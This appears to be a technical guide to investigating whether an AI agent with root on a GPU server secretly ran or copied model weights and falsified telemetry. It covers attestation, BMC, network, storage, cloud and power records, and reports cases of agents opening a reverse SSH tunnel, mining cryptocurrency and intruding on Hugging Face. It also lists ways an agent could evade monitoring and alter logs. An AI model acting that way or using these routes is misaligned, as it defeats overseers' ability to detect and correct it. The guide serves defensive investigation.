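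A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's activity, often by changing what the operating system reports. A search for one that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a matching hash. *Unmasking the unseen* (Groenewoud and Sprooten, 2025) describes much of the tooling for Linux rootkits as outdated.

Writing a kernel rootkit takes skill, but that probably no longer hinders an AI agent much. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyses a Linux malware framework that includes kernel rootkits. It cites evidence from the security company Check Point that the framework's development relied almost entirely on AI assistance.

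### What GPU attestation proves

None of these checks covers the firmware running on the card. NVIDIA's attestation does, as part of confidential-computing mode. Gu and colleagues describe the process for the H100:

1. NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each card. When the card starts, it measures its first firmware and certain security settings, and derives an attestation key from them. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
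2. The verifier, a program in the protected virtual machine, checks a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA. Three of them come through the kernel driver, including the root certificate on which the others depend. The verifier replaces that one with its own copy in case the driver is compromised. It also asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The card signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
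4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares the hashes. If any hash differs from the allowed values, the card fails.

Passing attestation shows that the card is a genuine NVIDIA product running approved firmware with the expected settings. It can also rule out an old, revoked firmware version. The investigator should check that the identity certificate belongs to the suspect card, since a valid report from another card would not show the state of this one.

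But the 64 records do not include the card's power draw or memory use. If the firmware correctly reports 28 GB in use and a compromised driver shows a figure near zero, the card would still pass attestation, because its firmware is what NVIDIA approved.

The GPU's signed report identifies the driver version, but a version number cannot show whether the code in the host's memory is still the code NVIDIA released. Intel documents a combined check that collects separate evidence from the protected virtual machine and from the GPU driver, then sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA to verify. The driver can't alter the signed report undetected. But the evidence about the virtual machine mostly concerns how it started, so it may not reveal that an agent later gained root and changed the driver.

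A report also describes the card only at the time of the request. To learn which firmware was running on the night of the incident, the investigator needs a report saved that night.

### Attacks on attestation

Attestation fails if someone obtains the secret keys behind it. Monfared and colleagues cite TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on confidential computing that uses hardware placed between a server's processor and its memory. They describe such attacks as practical and cheap, and note that NVIDIA considers advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protection.

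An agent that can only run software could not install that hardware, but it could benefit if a person installed it for the agent, or if someone had already extracted a usable key and shared it. Checking for revoked certificates helps only once the vendor knows the key was stolen.

Monfared and colleagues also list two attacks that need no physical access, Foreshadow and Plundervolt, which used software to break the protected areas of Intel processors. Both are old, and Intel has released fixes, so the investigator should check which processor updates the host had. These attacks are a reason to doubt the processor's half of a combined check, though they do not forge the GPU's own signature.

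### Whether the readings fit together

The investigator can also check the readings against each other, because an agent that invents one reading has to make the others agree with it. For example, a card that draws more power gets hotter after a delay, so faked power and temperature readings would have to show that delay.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports how power and temperature responded to load on NVIDIA L40S cards. Each workload ran for five minutes, with 20 NVML readings recorded ten times a second. When a heavy calculation started, power jumped from about 45 watts to 349 watts, while temperature took about 120 seconds to settle at 66°C. If an archive with readings every few seconds shows both reaching their new levels in the same sample, at least one of them is suspect.

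Once the temperature has settled, its rise should be roughly proportional to the extra power:

T ≈ T_idle + k × (P − P_idle)

The L40S idled at 44.6 watts and 29.8°C. The heavy calculation used another 304.3 watts and raised the temperature by 36.2°C, so *k* is about 0.119°C per watt. Applying that value to three of the other workloads gives:

| Workload | Power | Predicted temperature | Reported temperature |
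|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of cryptocurrency mining | 87.2 W | 34.9°C | 35.2°C |
| Copying GPU memory to the host | 33.6 W | 28.5°C | 25°C |
| Repeated memory access, as in a bit-flip attack | 237 W | 52.7°C | 65°C at the end |

The first prediction is very close and the last is off by 12 degrees, although nobody had tampered with the readings. The last run began with a warm card, and some runs may have used different cards of the same model. An investigator should therefore calculate *k* from the suspect card's own history before the compromise, and check how far the readings from that period differ from the predictions.

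A lowered clock speed is normal on a busy card. The L40S ran at 1,478 MHz under the heavy calculation and at 2,520 MHz under a light one, probably because the heavy one brought it close to its 350-watt limit.

Investigators can also compare the energy counter with the power readings. The counter can correctly show more energy than the readings imply, because the readings miss short bursts of work, but it should not show much less. A card that draws a steady 70 watts for ten minutes uses 42,000 joules, so if the counter rises by only 10,000, either a reading is false or the counter restarted.

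Real readings also vary slightly. In the mining imitation, power had a standard deviation of 0.5%, or about 0.44 watts. With readings rounded to whole watts and a roughly normal spread, any two would match by chance about 55% of the time. If each minute's variation is independent, the chance that one particular hour of 60 readings exactly repeats another is:

0.55^60 ≈ 3 × 10^−16

An exact repeat of that kind would be strong evidence that someone had copied old readings. But if an idle card's rounded readings match 99% of the time, the chance that all 60 match is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so a flat line from such a card is no reason for suspicion. An hour of varied readings does not rule out a more careful forgery.

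*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate test of the same kind, which compares a program's performance counters with a recording from a trusted run. Under controlled conditions, the test detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%. But *ShadowScope* assumes that the attacker lacks administrative access and that nobody can tamper with the counters, so the results do not carry over to an agent with root.

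### Odd readings without tampering

The mining imitation produced the strangest readings in the L40S study. Utilisation stayed at 0% for the whole run, while power was about twice the idle level and the clock averaged 2,422 MHz. Nobody had falsified the utilisation figure, but an investigator who saw these readings on a suspect host might conclude that someone had.

Benda and colleagues describe the combination as uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload, but that seems too strong. Their own inference run, which they class as normal, also showed 0% utilisation with a high clock and less than 90 watts. Data traffic to the host distinguished the inference run, at 627 KB per second, from the mining imitation, at 41 KB per second.

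A card can also keep its clock high because a program has an open session, even if that program is not computing. A loaded model waiting for requests could therefore produce the same pattern, so the pattern is worth investigating in a case of stolen weights, though not as evidence of falsified telemetry.

Copying data out of GPU memory was even easier to overlook. In the run meant to imitate the theft of model weights, a program repeatedly copied 1 GB from the card to the host. Utilisation was 0%, and power was 11 watts below idle.

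NVML reported average traffic of only 603 KB per second in that run. At that rate, a single 1 GB copy would take almost 28 minutes, much longer than the run lasted. Either the reading missed nearly all the traffic or the program did not work as described. An investigator who found this contradiction in an archive after a compromise could easily mistake it for tampering.

This evidence comes from a small study, apparently with one run per workload, so its exact figures should not serve as thresholds. But it does show that readings can disagree on a machine nobody has tampered with. The investigator should look for an ordinary explanation in the card's history, and compare the readings with an external power meter if there is one.

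### Fake GPUs and hidden miners

People have had financial reasons to misrepresent GPUs for years. None of the cases described here is known to involve an altered NVIDIA driver, but they show what kinds of evidence revealed the deception.

In 2024, io.net, a marketplace for renting other people's GPUs, discovered that much of its supply was fake. Users had registered nonexistent GPUs in the hope of earning the company's cryptocurrency. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect.

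Outsiders, most prominently the investor Martin Shkreli, had questioned io.net's figures because they seemed inconsistent. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the network had recently shown more than half a million nodes. io.net's tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but people had gamed that number too, and the final count was around 12,000.

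By that count, only one in ten GPUs that had passed verification was real and usable. The figures come from a chief executive who was answering critics. The last figure counts only GPUs that were also active and suitable for grouping into clusters, so it may leave out some genuine cards.

Real workloads exposed many of the fakes. According to *Token and Reward Related News*, a weak source made up of community notes, io.net sent heavy jobs to suspected machines and banned those that could not finish them. io.net's documentation page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly puzzle that each machine must solve to show that its hardware is genuine.

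Mining malware tries to hide that a GPU is working. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that used fake download sites to reach people likely to own powerful graphics cards. Every five seconds, the malware checked whether certain programs were running, GPU use was high or the computer was not idle, and it stopped mining if any of these was true. It also ran inside a genuine Microsoft program, so a list of running programs showed a trusted name.

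Cyble's *Fake MSI Afterburner Sites Delivering Coin-Miner* (2022) describes a miner with an option to pause and clear GPU memory when chosen programs started. Anyone who checked the computer with one of those programs would probably see an idle GPU, and the reading would be accurate. An agent could hide a copied model in the same way, without falsifying any readings.

A monitoring archive is more likely than an occasional look at nvidia-smi to reveal a program that frees GPU memory when engineers log in, because the archive also covers the hours when nobody is there. The investigator can compare the times when memory use fell with the times when engineers logged in. If memory use fell by 28 GB shortly after each login and rose by the same amount after each logout, a program was probably reacting to the engineers' sessions.

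The detections Microsoft lists for the campaign do not depend on GPU readings. They look for the miner's programs starting, the changes that let the miner survive a restart, and the remote-access software that installed it. Microsoft also found more of the attackers' servers through a reused security certificate.

Some cryptocurrency-mining malware has falsified CPU readings. Trend Micro's *Cryptocurrency-mining Malware Targets Linux Systems, Uses Rootkit for Stealth* describes a rootkit that hid the miner from the list of running programs but failed to hide the high CPU load. CoinGeek reported that Skidmap, another Linux miner, faked both CPU and network statistics. An investigator with only the host's readings could have detected the first miner from its CPU load, but would have needed other records to detect Skidmap.

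### Timed tests on the live GPU

io.net's heavy jobs are a simple form of challenge test. The investigator sends the GPU a calculation with a known answer and measures how long the reply takes on a separate, trusted clock. A compromised host can report any utilisation it likes, but it cannot make a busy card finish work at the speed of an idle one.

Monfared and colleagues tried several tests. In one, a T4 card had to find an input whose hash fell below a target value. The card replied more slowly when it was also running a language model, and a larger model slowed it more. Solving times vary widely by chance, so this test needs many samples. A test with a fixed sequence of steps gave more consistent times, and one based on large matrix multiplications detected competition for the parts of an H100 that do most AI work.

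Those tests work by competing with a running model, so they could miss one that is loaded but idle. A test of GPU memory is better at detecting an idle model. The challenger first fills much of the memory with random data. At an unpredictable time, it sends a new random number, which the card must combine with the stored data to produce an answer. If the data has moved to the host's memory, the card has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer.

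On an H100 with 60 GB of test data, moving the data added more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart in 550 measurements. When the card was also running a 72-billion-parameter model, part of the test data no longer fit and the replies became slower. The difference was still visible in remote tests.

The test data has to be large enough to leave no room for the model. If *C* is the card's memory, *M* is the size of the smallest model of interest and *S* is the size of the test data, then:

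S > C − M

To detect a 28 GB model on an 80 GB card, the investigator needs more than 52 GB of test data (*S*), so 60 GB is enough. A 14 GB model would fit alongside 60 GB of test data, so the investigator would need more than 66 GB to detect it.

A single test can miss a program that unloads its model as soon as the test begins, like the miners that paused. Repeated tests at random times make this harder. Suppose the model displaces the test data for 10% of the time, and each test detects it whenever it does. The chance that 30 tests all miss it is:

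0.9^30 ≈ 4%

Monfared and colleagues chose each interval at random between zero and two minutes, so 30 tests would take about half an hour.

They have not measured how often their tests give false alarms or miss a hidden model, and they leave thresholds for later work, so the investigator would have to set one using an identical card on a clean machine. Their method of identifying hardware detects only the GPU model, so it cannot show which of several identical cards produced an answer. Filling GPU memory can overwrite remains of weights that a program has released, so any attempt to copy that memory should come first.

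A challenge test directly checks only the card's current state, so a card that passes may have held the model in memory until yesterday. A failed test is more useful if the card can't provide memory that nvidia-smi reports as free, because the current reading is then probably false. The investigator can look for the altered component and try to find out when it was altered, and should distrust archived readings from that date onwards.

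## Records kept outside the machine: management controllers, networks, storage and cloud accounts

A challenge test can reveal hidden activity on a GPU now, but the investigator usually needs to know what the GPU was doing during the incident. If the agent already had root on the host by then, the host's own records are in doubt. Other records may exist in the server's BMC, the network switches, the storage that supplied the server's files, and the systems that managed the cluster or cloud account. These records describe the GPU in less detail than NVML does, but any of them may contradict a false reading.

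### How a management controller reads a GPU

A BMC has its own processor and operating system, usually has its own network port, and keeps running while the server is switched off. Data-centre GPUs have a slow management connection in addition to the PCIe connection that the driver uses. The BMC can use the management connection to read temperature or power from the card's firmware without involving the driver. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards, a second small controller collects the readings from the cards and passes them to the BMC.

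An altered driver therefore does not affect the BMC's readings. If the monitoring archive shows a card drawing a steady 70 watts from 03:00 to 03:10 while the BMC recorded around 400 watts, software on the host probably falsified the lower figure. Altered firmware on the card could give both the driver and the BMC false readings, although signature checks make this much harder.

NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* covers the BMC in the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server. Redfish is an industry standard for managing servers over a network. On this server, it gives an administrator access to:

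- temperature, power and cooling sensors, with a separate report for the GPU tray;
- the health of the power supplies, fans, processors and memory modules;
- a list of the PCIe devices in the server;
- the GPU power limit;
- the event log.

The feature list does not mention GPU memory in use, utilisation or running programs. The BMC would probably reveal a busy card, but an investigator could easily miss a model that is loaded and waiting for requests. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* gives the titles of a telemetry catalogue and an out-of-band management specification for eight-GPU Hopper boards. The investigator could ask NVIDIA or the server's vendor for both documents to find out what the suspect server's BMC can read.

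For most sensors, a BMC reports the current value and keeps little or no history, so the operator has past readings only if another system collected them. One such system is DPS, NVIDIA's power-management software, which collects power use and performance data from DGX servers over Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*. The operator chooses how often to collect, and readings a minute apart can miss a short test of a stolen model.

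The event log covers a longer period. It would not normally record a model being loaded, but it is useful for dating restarts, power cuts and hardware faults. Suppose the GPU's energy counter went back to zero at 02:50. A restart logged by the BMC at 02:48 would explain the reset. If the BMC logged no restart, somebody may have reloaded the driver while the server stayed on, which is worth investigating if an agent had root that night.

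### How an agent could reach the management controller

The agent can sometimes reach a BMC, because a BMC can usually communicate with the host. On the DGX B200, an administrator can set up an internal network connection between the two, and the BMC already has a fixed address on it. According to NVIDIA, using this connection still requires a BMC username and password. An agent with root could find them if an engineer left them in a script on the host.

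Many servers also have an older local connection that uses IPMI, the management standard that preceded Redfish. Unless the operator has restricted this connection, root on the host can often use it to create a BMC administrator account without knowing any password. The agent could then log in to that account over the network.

Attackers can also get into a BMC through firmware flaws. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* describes a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx BMC software that lets an attacker bypass the login through the Redfish host interface. It affects version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity 10.0, the highest possible score.

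The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in that catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

NIST's record does not list the DGX B200 as affected. NVIDIA's Redfish examples for that server contain AMI's name in several places, so its BMC probably runs AMI software, but that alone does not make it vulnerable. The investigator should ask the vendor whether the installed version contains the fix. If it doesn't, the BMC belongs in the "possibly reached" category from the moment the agent could have had root on the host.

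When the suspect host is a virtual machine, the BMC belongs to the underlying physical server. Root access inside the virtual machine does not normally include the BMC's local connections, so the BMC's readings are better evidence in that case. A cloud customer would have to ask the provider for them.

### Checking the controller's accounts and log

The investigator should query the BMC through its own network port from a clean machine, because requests sent through the suspect host rely on software the agent could have changed. The investigator should first save the list of accounts and their roles. An administrator account that the operator cannot explain is strong evidence that somebody took control of the BMC, although the agent could also have used an existing account.

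On the DGX B200, Redfish returns the event log 75 entries at a time, so copying a longer log takes more than one request. The first and last entries also matter. If the log begins on the night of the incident, somebody may have cleared it or reset the BMC to factory settings.

A log that ends early may have filled up. NVIDIA's example configuration sets the server's firmware to stop logging when the event log is full. With that setting, a log that filled up in May might have no entries from July.

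Some settings also preserve evidence of an intruder's actions. A change to the boot order on the DGX B200 lasts until somebody resets it, so the investigator can compare the order with that of an identical server. The BMC normally installs only firmware newer than the current version, and an administrator has to turn on a separate option to install an older one. If the installed version is older than the one in the operator's records, somebody has probably used that option.

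BMCs can also send events to another machine as they happen. NVIDIA lists this feature for the DGX B200, and Cisco documents it for one of its GPU servers. If the operator turned on forwarding before the incident, the receiving machine may still hold entries that are missing from the BMC.

### What the network saw

Model weights are large, so moving them between machines normally leaves a visible trace on the network. Switches and routers can export flow records, which summarise each connection by its two addresses, start and end times, and packet and byte counts, but don't include the data it carried.

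For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each:

70 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bytes = 140 GB = 1,120 gigabits

1,120 gigabits / 10 gigabits per second = 112 seconds

Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to make a model smaller, would reduce the size to 35 GB.

| Network speed | 140 GB | 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 18 min 40 s | 4 min 40 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 s | 28 s |
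| 100 Gbit/s | 11.2 s | 2.8 s |
| 400 Gbit/s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |

These are minimum times, because disks and other traffic usually slow a transfer down. They can help clear an agent. If an agent had access to the weights for only 60 seconds and the only connection ran at 10 Gbit/s, it could have moved at most 75 GB of the 140 GB model.

Many switches examine only a sample of packets to reduce processing load, but sampling hardly matters for a transfer of model weights. At 1,500 bytes per packet, 140 GB takes about 93 million packets. A switch that samples one packet in 4,096 would record about 22,800 of them, enough to estimate the size of the transfer to within about 1%.

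Use of the model is much harder to detect this way. A short question and answer might take only ten packets, with about a 0.2% chance that any of them is sampled. Sampled flow records could therefore show the weights arriving at 02:10 but miss a few dozen requests to the model at 03:00.

A program could also move the weights slowly. Sending 140 GB over 24 hours takes only about 13 megabits per second, which would barely show on a graph of a busy network. The total is still 140 GB, so the investigator should add up the bytes sent between each pair of machines over several days as well as look for sudden peaks.

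Firewall logs record connections that cross from one network into another, including blocked attempts. They help find model weights that left the company, but a copy between two machines in the same cluster may never pass through a firewall. GPU clusters often have a separate fast network for traffic between GPUs, and the operator may keep no flow records for it. The investigator should check which of the suspect host's network connections each log covers.

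Operators keep flow records and firewall logs for between a few days and a year or more. An agent with root on the host controls what traffic the host sends, but that access alone does not let it change a switch's byte count.

### What the storage recorded

Unlike flow records, a storage system can show which files were read. The read logs of an object store, a service that holds named files and delivers them over the network, can give the file's name, the time of the request, the account and machine address it came from, and the number of bytes sent. But many cloud services log individual reads only if the customer turns this on, and the logs may arrive hours late.

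Large models are usually stored as many files. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is stored in 30 files, and the log shows one machine reading all of them within three minutes. That machine almost certainly received a complete copy. If it read only four, it did not get a working model from that store, though it may have found the other files elsewhere.

File servers, which provide shared folders to a cluster, often record less detail. Many log how much data each machine read but not which files, unless the operator has turned on detailed auditing. With some widely used settings, the server also accepts the user ID sent by the host without checking it. An agent with root could therefore read the weights under another user's ID, and the server would log that ID. The investigator can rely on the time and the amount of data in such an entry, but not on the user.

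An ordinary job can leave the same trace as a theft, because inference servers often fetch their weights each time they start. The investigator should compare the transfer with the scheduler's records and with the same machine's traffic on other days.

### When there was no transfer to see

The lack of a network transfer on the night of the incident doesn't prove that nobody loaded the model. If the weights were already on the host's disk, a program could load them without using the network. At 5 GB per second, reading 140 GB from a local disk takes 28 seconds. The host may also have kept the files in its main memory after an earlier job.

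In these cases the transfer happened earlier, perhaps weeks before the agent arrived. The investigator should search the network and storage records back to the machine's last reinstall, or as far back as the logs go. A legitimate download from three weeks ago would show that the model was available on the host, but not who loaded it later.

The copy may also have come over the separate GPU network, or from another host that had fetched the weights legitimately. If no records cover those routes, a clean firewall log is only weak evidence that the agent did not run the model.

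### Instance, billing, identity and scheduler records

An agent with access to a company's cloud account could run the copied model on another GPU machine in that account, perhaps in a different region, instead of on the host that investigators are examining. The first host's telemetry would then correctly show that it was idle. Cloud providers log requests to create, start, stop and delete virtual machines, usually with the time to the second, so the investigator should check the whole account for machines that nobody recognises. On Amazon's service, customers can search the past 90 days of these requests by default.

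Billing records can confirm how long a machine existed, but a rented GPU normally costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The records can therefore help find an extra machine, but are almost no help in finding an extra model on a machine the company was already renting. The investigator also needs the itemised bill, because a short rental would not stand out in the total. Six hours on an eight-GPU machine, at an assumed $30 an hour for the machine, costs $180, which is 0.036% of a $500,000 monthly bill.

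Identity logs record logins and when temporary credentials are issued. Investigators can use them to connect a credential issued to the suspect host at 02:44 with a read of the weights at 02:46, even if the read came from a different address. The logs identify only the credential, which several agents may have held.

The scheduler's records show which job had which GPUs, under whose account and for how long. Slurm can keep these records in a database away from the GPU machines, but figures such as a job's memory use come from the machine that ran the job.

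A scheduler doesn't record work started outside it, so its records are most useful alongside the BMC's. If the BMC shows a card drawing 500 watts for half an hour and the scheduler had assigned no job to it, somebody was using the card without going through the scheduler. The GPU was not idle, but the user could have been an engineer running a test rather than the agent.

A cluster administrator can usually change the scheduler's records. A cloud account administrator can generally turn off optional logs and delete the customer's copies. The provider's billing records, and often its basic activity history, are outside the customer's control.

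### Monitoring from a separate network processor

Some servers have a network card with its own processor and operating system, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. When the server's traffic goes through this card, software on the card can record connections without relying on the host, in at least as much detail as a switch. These records could show weights arriving or requests reaching the model, but not what the GPU did with them.

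The BlueField card has to be in the right mode, because operators can also run it as an ordinary network card. That leaves any traffic monitoring to the host. NVIDIA's *Unsupported BMC Functionalities in NIC Mode* lists the sensors for the card's temperature, power and network link state among the functions unavailable in that mode.

The investigator should find out whether root on the host could have changed the network card's settings, because operators can block this but don't always. Servers with several network cards may also send GPU traffic through one that nobody monitors.

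### What the hypervisor can see

When a cloud provider attaches a GPU directly to a virtual machine (passthrough), the driver inside the virtual machine sends commands straight to the card. The hypervisor tracks which virtual machine has the card and when it was attached. It can also measure the virtual machine's processor use and any disk and network traffic that goes through virtual devices.

The provider normally cannot see the GPU's memory use, utilisation or list of programs, because the driver that collects these readings runs inside the virtual machine. Running nvidia-smi on the physical server would not help, because that server's operating system no longer controls the card. Even if the provider could read the card's registers directly, it is unlikely to have logged them on the night of the incident.

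If the provider also gives the virtual machine direct access to a network card or disk, the hypervisor may not be able to monitor that traffic either. Its records could then show that a virtual machine with a GPU was running at 03:00, but almost nothing about what the machine was doing.

Investigators have better records when several virtual machines share one GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. Part of the driver then runs on the physical server, where the provider can measure how much of the GPU each virtual machine uses. An agent with root inside one virtual machine cannot alter those measurements unless it escapes to the physical server.

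### The ROME case

A firewall exposed an agent's unauthorised GPU use during the training of ROME, a model designed to carry out tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes the incident in a short passage on safety.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team had seen nothing unusual in its training curves and at first suspected an ordinary problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker.

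But the violations kept recurring, at irregular times and during several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and records of the training episodes. The outbound traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic.

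In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection starts from the inside, so it gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections and lets someone outside control the machine. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It was not told to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The times alone might have proved little, because a large training run may have some agent running code almost constantly. If episodes that run code take up 95% of the time on a server, the chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall within them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they take up only 20%, the chance is about one in ten million. The logged commands are the stronger evidence because they show how the traffic came about.

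*Let It Flow* does not give dates, the number of alerts or the amount of mining, and it includes none of the logs, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also does not report what the GPU readings showed during the mining or whether the agent tried to alter any record. The case still resembles one that an investigator of stolen weights would face, because the first warning came from equipment outside the training servers and the team needed the agent's own logs to explain it.

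Responders may also trace an outside alert to an agent and then take no further action. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported that something in the research environment was scanning for open network ports. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Investigators should therefore review closed alerts from the weeks before an incident, including those already explained.

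### How Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first noticed the July break-in by connecting separate security signals that a language model had helped to sort. It published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces that account's summary.

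Hugging Face used its own logs and the agent's to reconstruct about 17,600 actions the agent took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agent had gained root on a code sandbox that belonged to another company's customer and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from that sandbox. It then matched the actions in them with its own platform logs, mainly from the machines that process datasets and from its API, the interface programs use to access its service.

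Much of what the agent sent was in encrypted pieces. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. It estimates that the work took hours rather than the usual days.

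The sandbox logs have the same weakness as a compromised GPU host's logs, because the agent had root where they were stored. An action that also appears in Hugging Face's records is much more certain than one that appears only in the sandbox. The company's logs vary in reliability, since the agent had reached some of the machines that process datasets. The API logs may be better protected. The agent received the output of its commands partly through the API, so requests carrying stolen data could appear there even if somebody had altered the logs on the machine that sent the data. Hugging Face did not report in its summary how many of the 17,600 actions it confirmed with its platform logs.

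A third set of records came from outside both places. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* is a threat-intelligence company's account of two public repositories where the agent left files to collect later. The company's monitoring listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen data. The company's own timestamps, which an agent with root on the sandbox could not have changed, run from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. That is only about 8% of the attack's duration, but it includes the period when the agent was extending its access.

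An investigator of a GPU incident could combine records in the same way. The agent's transcript might contain a command to load the model at 02:10, the object store might log the transfer of the weights at 02:11, and the BMC might record a rise in the card's power draw at 02:15. The agent would need access to three control domains to falsify all of these records.

### Access needed to change each source

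The assumptions about the container and the agent's credentials are the same as in the earlier table of access levels. The last column leaves out any root access to the host that the agent could gain by restarting the host through the BMC. "Yes" means the agent could change or delete records, or stop new ones from being made.

| Source | Root inside a container | Root on the host | Administrator of cluster or cloud account | Control of the management controller |
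|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC readings and event log | No | Possibly, through a local connection or a firmware flaw | By way of root on the host | Yes |
| Stored history of BMC readings | No | New readings only, if it can control the BMC | Yes, if the collector runs in the cluster or account | New readings only |
| Switch flow records | No | No | Cloud flow logs: yes; physical switches: no | No |
| Firewall log | No | No | Cloud firewall: often; separate firewall: no | No |
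| Object-store read log | No | No | Yes, unless a storage lock protects it | No |
| File-server read log | No | Can make it record a false user | Yes, if the server runs in the cluster or account | No |
| Instance and identity logs | No | No | Customer's copies: yes; provider's basic history: usually no | No |
| Billing records | No | No | Customer's copies only | No |
| Scheduler records | No | Only what the host reports about its own jobs | Yes | No |
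| Separate network processor | No | Possibly, unless the operator has blocked access from the host | Yes, if the cluster or account manages it | Possibly |
| Hypervisor records, where the host is a virtual machine | No | No | Company's own hypervisor: possibly; cloud provider's: no | Possibly, by restarting the physical server into another system |

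## Power measurement as an independent check

A BMC usually gets a GPU's power reading from the card's own firmware. A power meter measures the electricity flowing into the card, the server or the rack, so its reading does not depend on the firmware, the driver or NVML. Many data centres already meter their racks to bill customers and avoid overloading circuits, so a meter may have been running during the incident.

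### Why a working GPU draws power

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as:

P = r × F + P_0

A card's power draw is *P_0* + *rF*, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy used per operation, and *P_0* is the power the card uses without computing. An agent with root can make nvidia-smi show 70 watts during heavy work, but the power supply still has to deliver what the card actually draws. To lower the actual draw, the agent has to compute less, compute more slowly or use less energy per operation.

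The last option has a large effect. In tests on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, Kimpson and colleagues measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the calculation that used the most energy and 0.786 for the one that used the least, which multiplied zeros stored as 8-bit numbers. A card that draws 300 watts for a minute uses 18,000 joules, so at those rates it could have carried out anywhere from about 9 × 10^14 to 2.3 × 10^16 operations.

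A power meter is therefore poor at measuring how much a GPU computed, but its readings are much better as evidence against a record that the GPU was idle.

### Where to measure

| Point of measurement | Resolution | What shares the reading | Could the agent reach the meter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the card's supply cable | Up to 10 million samples per second in published studies | One GPU | No, if a separate computer records the readings |
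| Server power supply | Usually one reading per second or slower | Everything in the server, including fans and processors | Possibly, because the BMC normally reads it |
| Rack power unit | Often one reading per second | Every server in the rack, and often network switches | Possibly, if the unit is on a network the agent could use |
| Facility meter | From several readings per second to one every 15 minutes or longer | The whole building | Rarely |

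*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that, on a server shared by several users, the power supply's readings overstated one job's energy use by a factor of about 11. Subtracting the server's idle power did not help, because other jobs were using the remaining cards.

On another cluster, the job had a server to itself. The server used 210.9 kilojoules, while NVML readings for the working GPU came to 54.5 kilojoules. Seven idle cards, the processor and the fans accounted for most of the difference. The increases in power above idle were closer, at 349 watts for the server and 270 watts for the GPU. An investigator should therefore compare increases, and only when the scheduler and other records show that nobody else was using the server.

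Rack power units combine more machines in each reading, but operators are more likely to have saved the readings. In the Kuma cluster, which uses H100 and L40S GPUs, the units sample power 4,000 times a second and provide one reading per second for each rack, according to *Green500* (2026). An exporter collects the readings over the network, and Prometheus stores them.

With that arrangement, the meter is out-of-band, but an agent that could reach the Prometheus archive could still change the stored readings. Many rack units also have their own login for remote management. The investigator should find out whether the agent could have obtained that password, and compare the archive with any history stored in the unit.

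A single GPU can easily disappear in a rack total. If a rack draws 30 kilowatts, a rise of 270 watts is only 0.9%. Averaging helps when the background variation is random. Suppose that one-second readings vary with a standard deviation of 300 watts and that each reading is independent. The uncertainty in the difference between two one-minute averages is:

√2 × 300 W / √60 ≈ 55 W

A rise of 270 watts is almost five times that, so it would stand out. But a legitimate job that started on another server at the same time could cause the same rise, and averaging would not remove it. To rule that out, the investigator needs the scheduler's records for the whole rack.

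One GPU's power draw is almost certainly too small to detect in a whole building's power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a single GPU using 600 watts would add 0.006% to that.

Facility meters could still reveal large training runs, in which many GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that took at least two readings per second. All the power data came from a simulation in which the main training run made up 90% of the peak AI load. Other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. The detector would not help much if an agent had copied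 a model to use it rather than train it, because answering requests does not produce a steady rhythm.

### Comparing wall power with NVML

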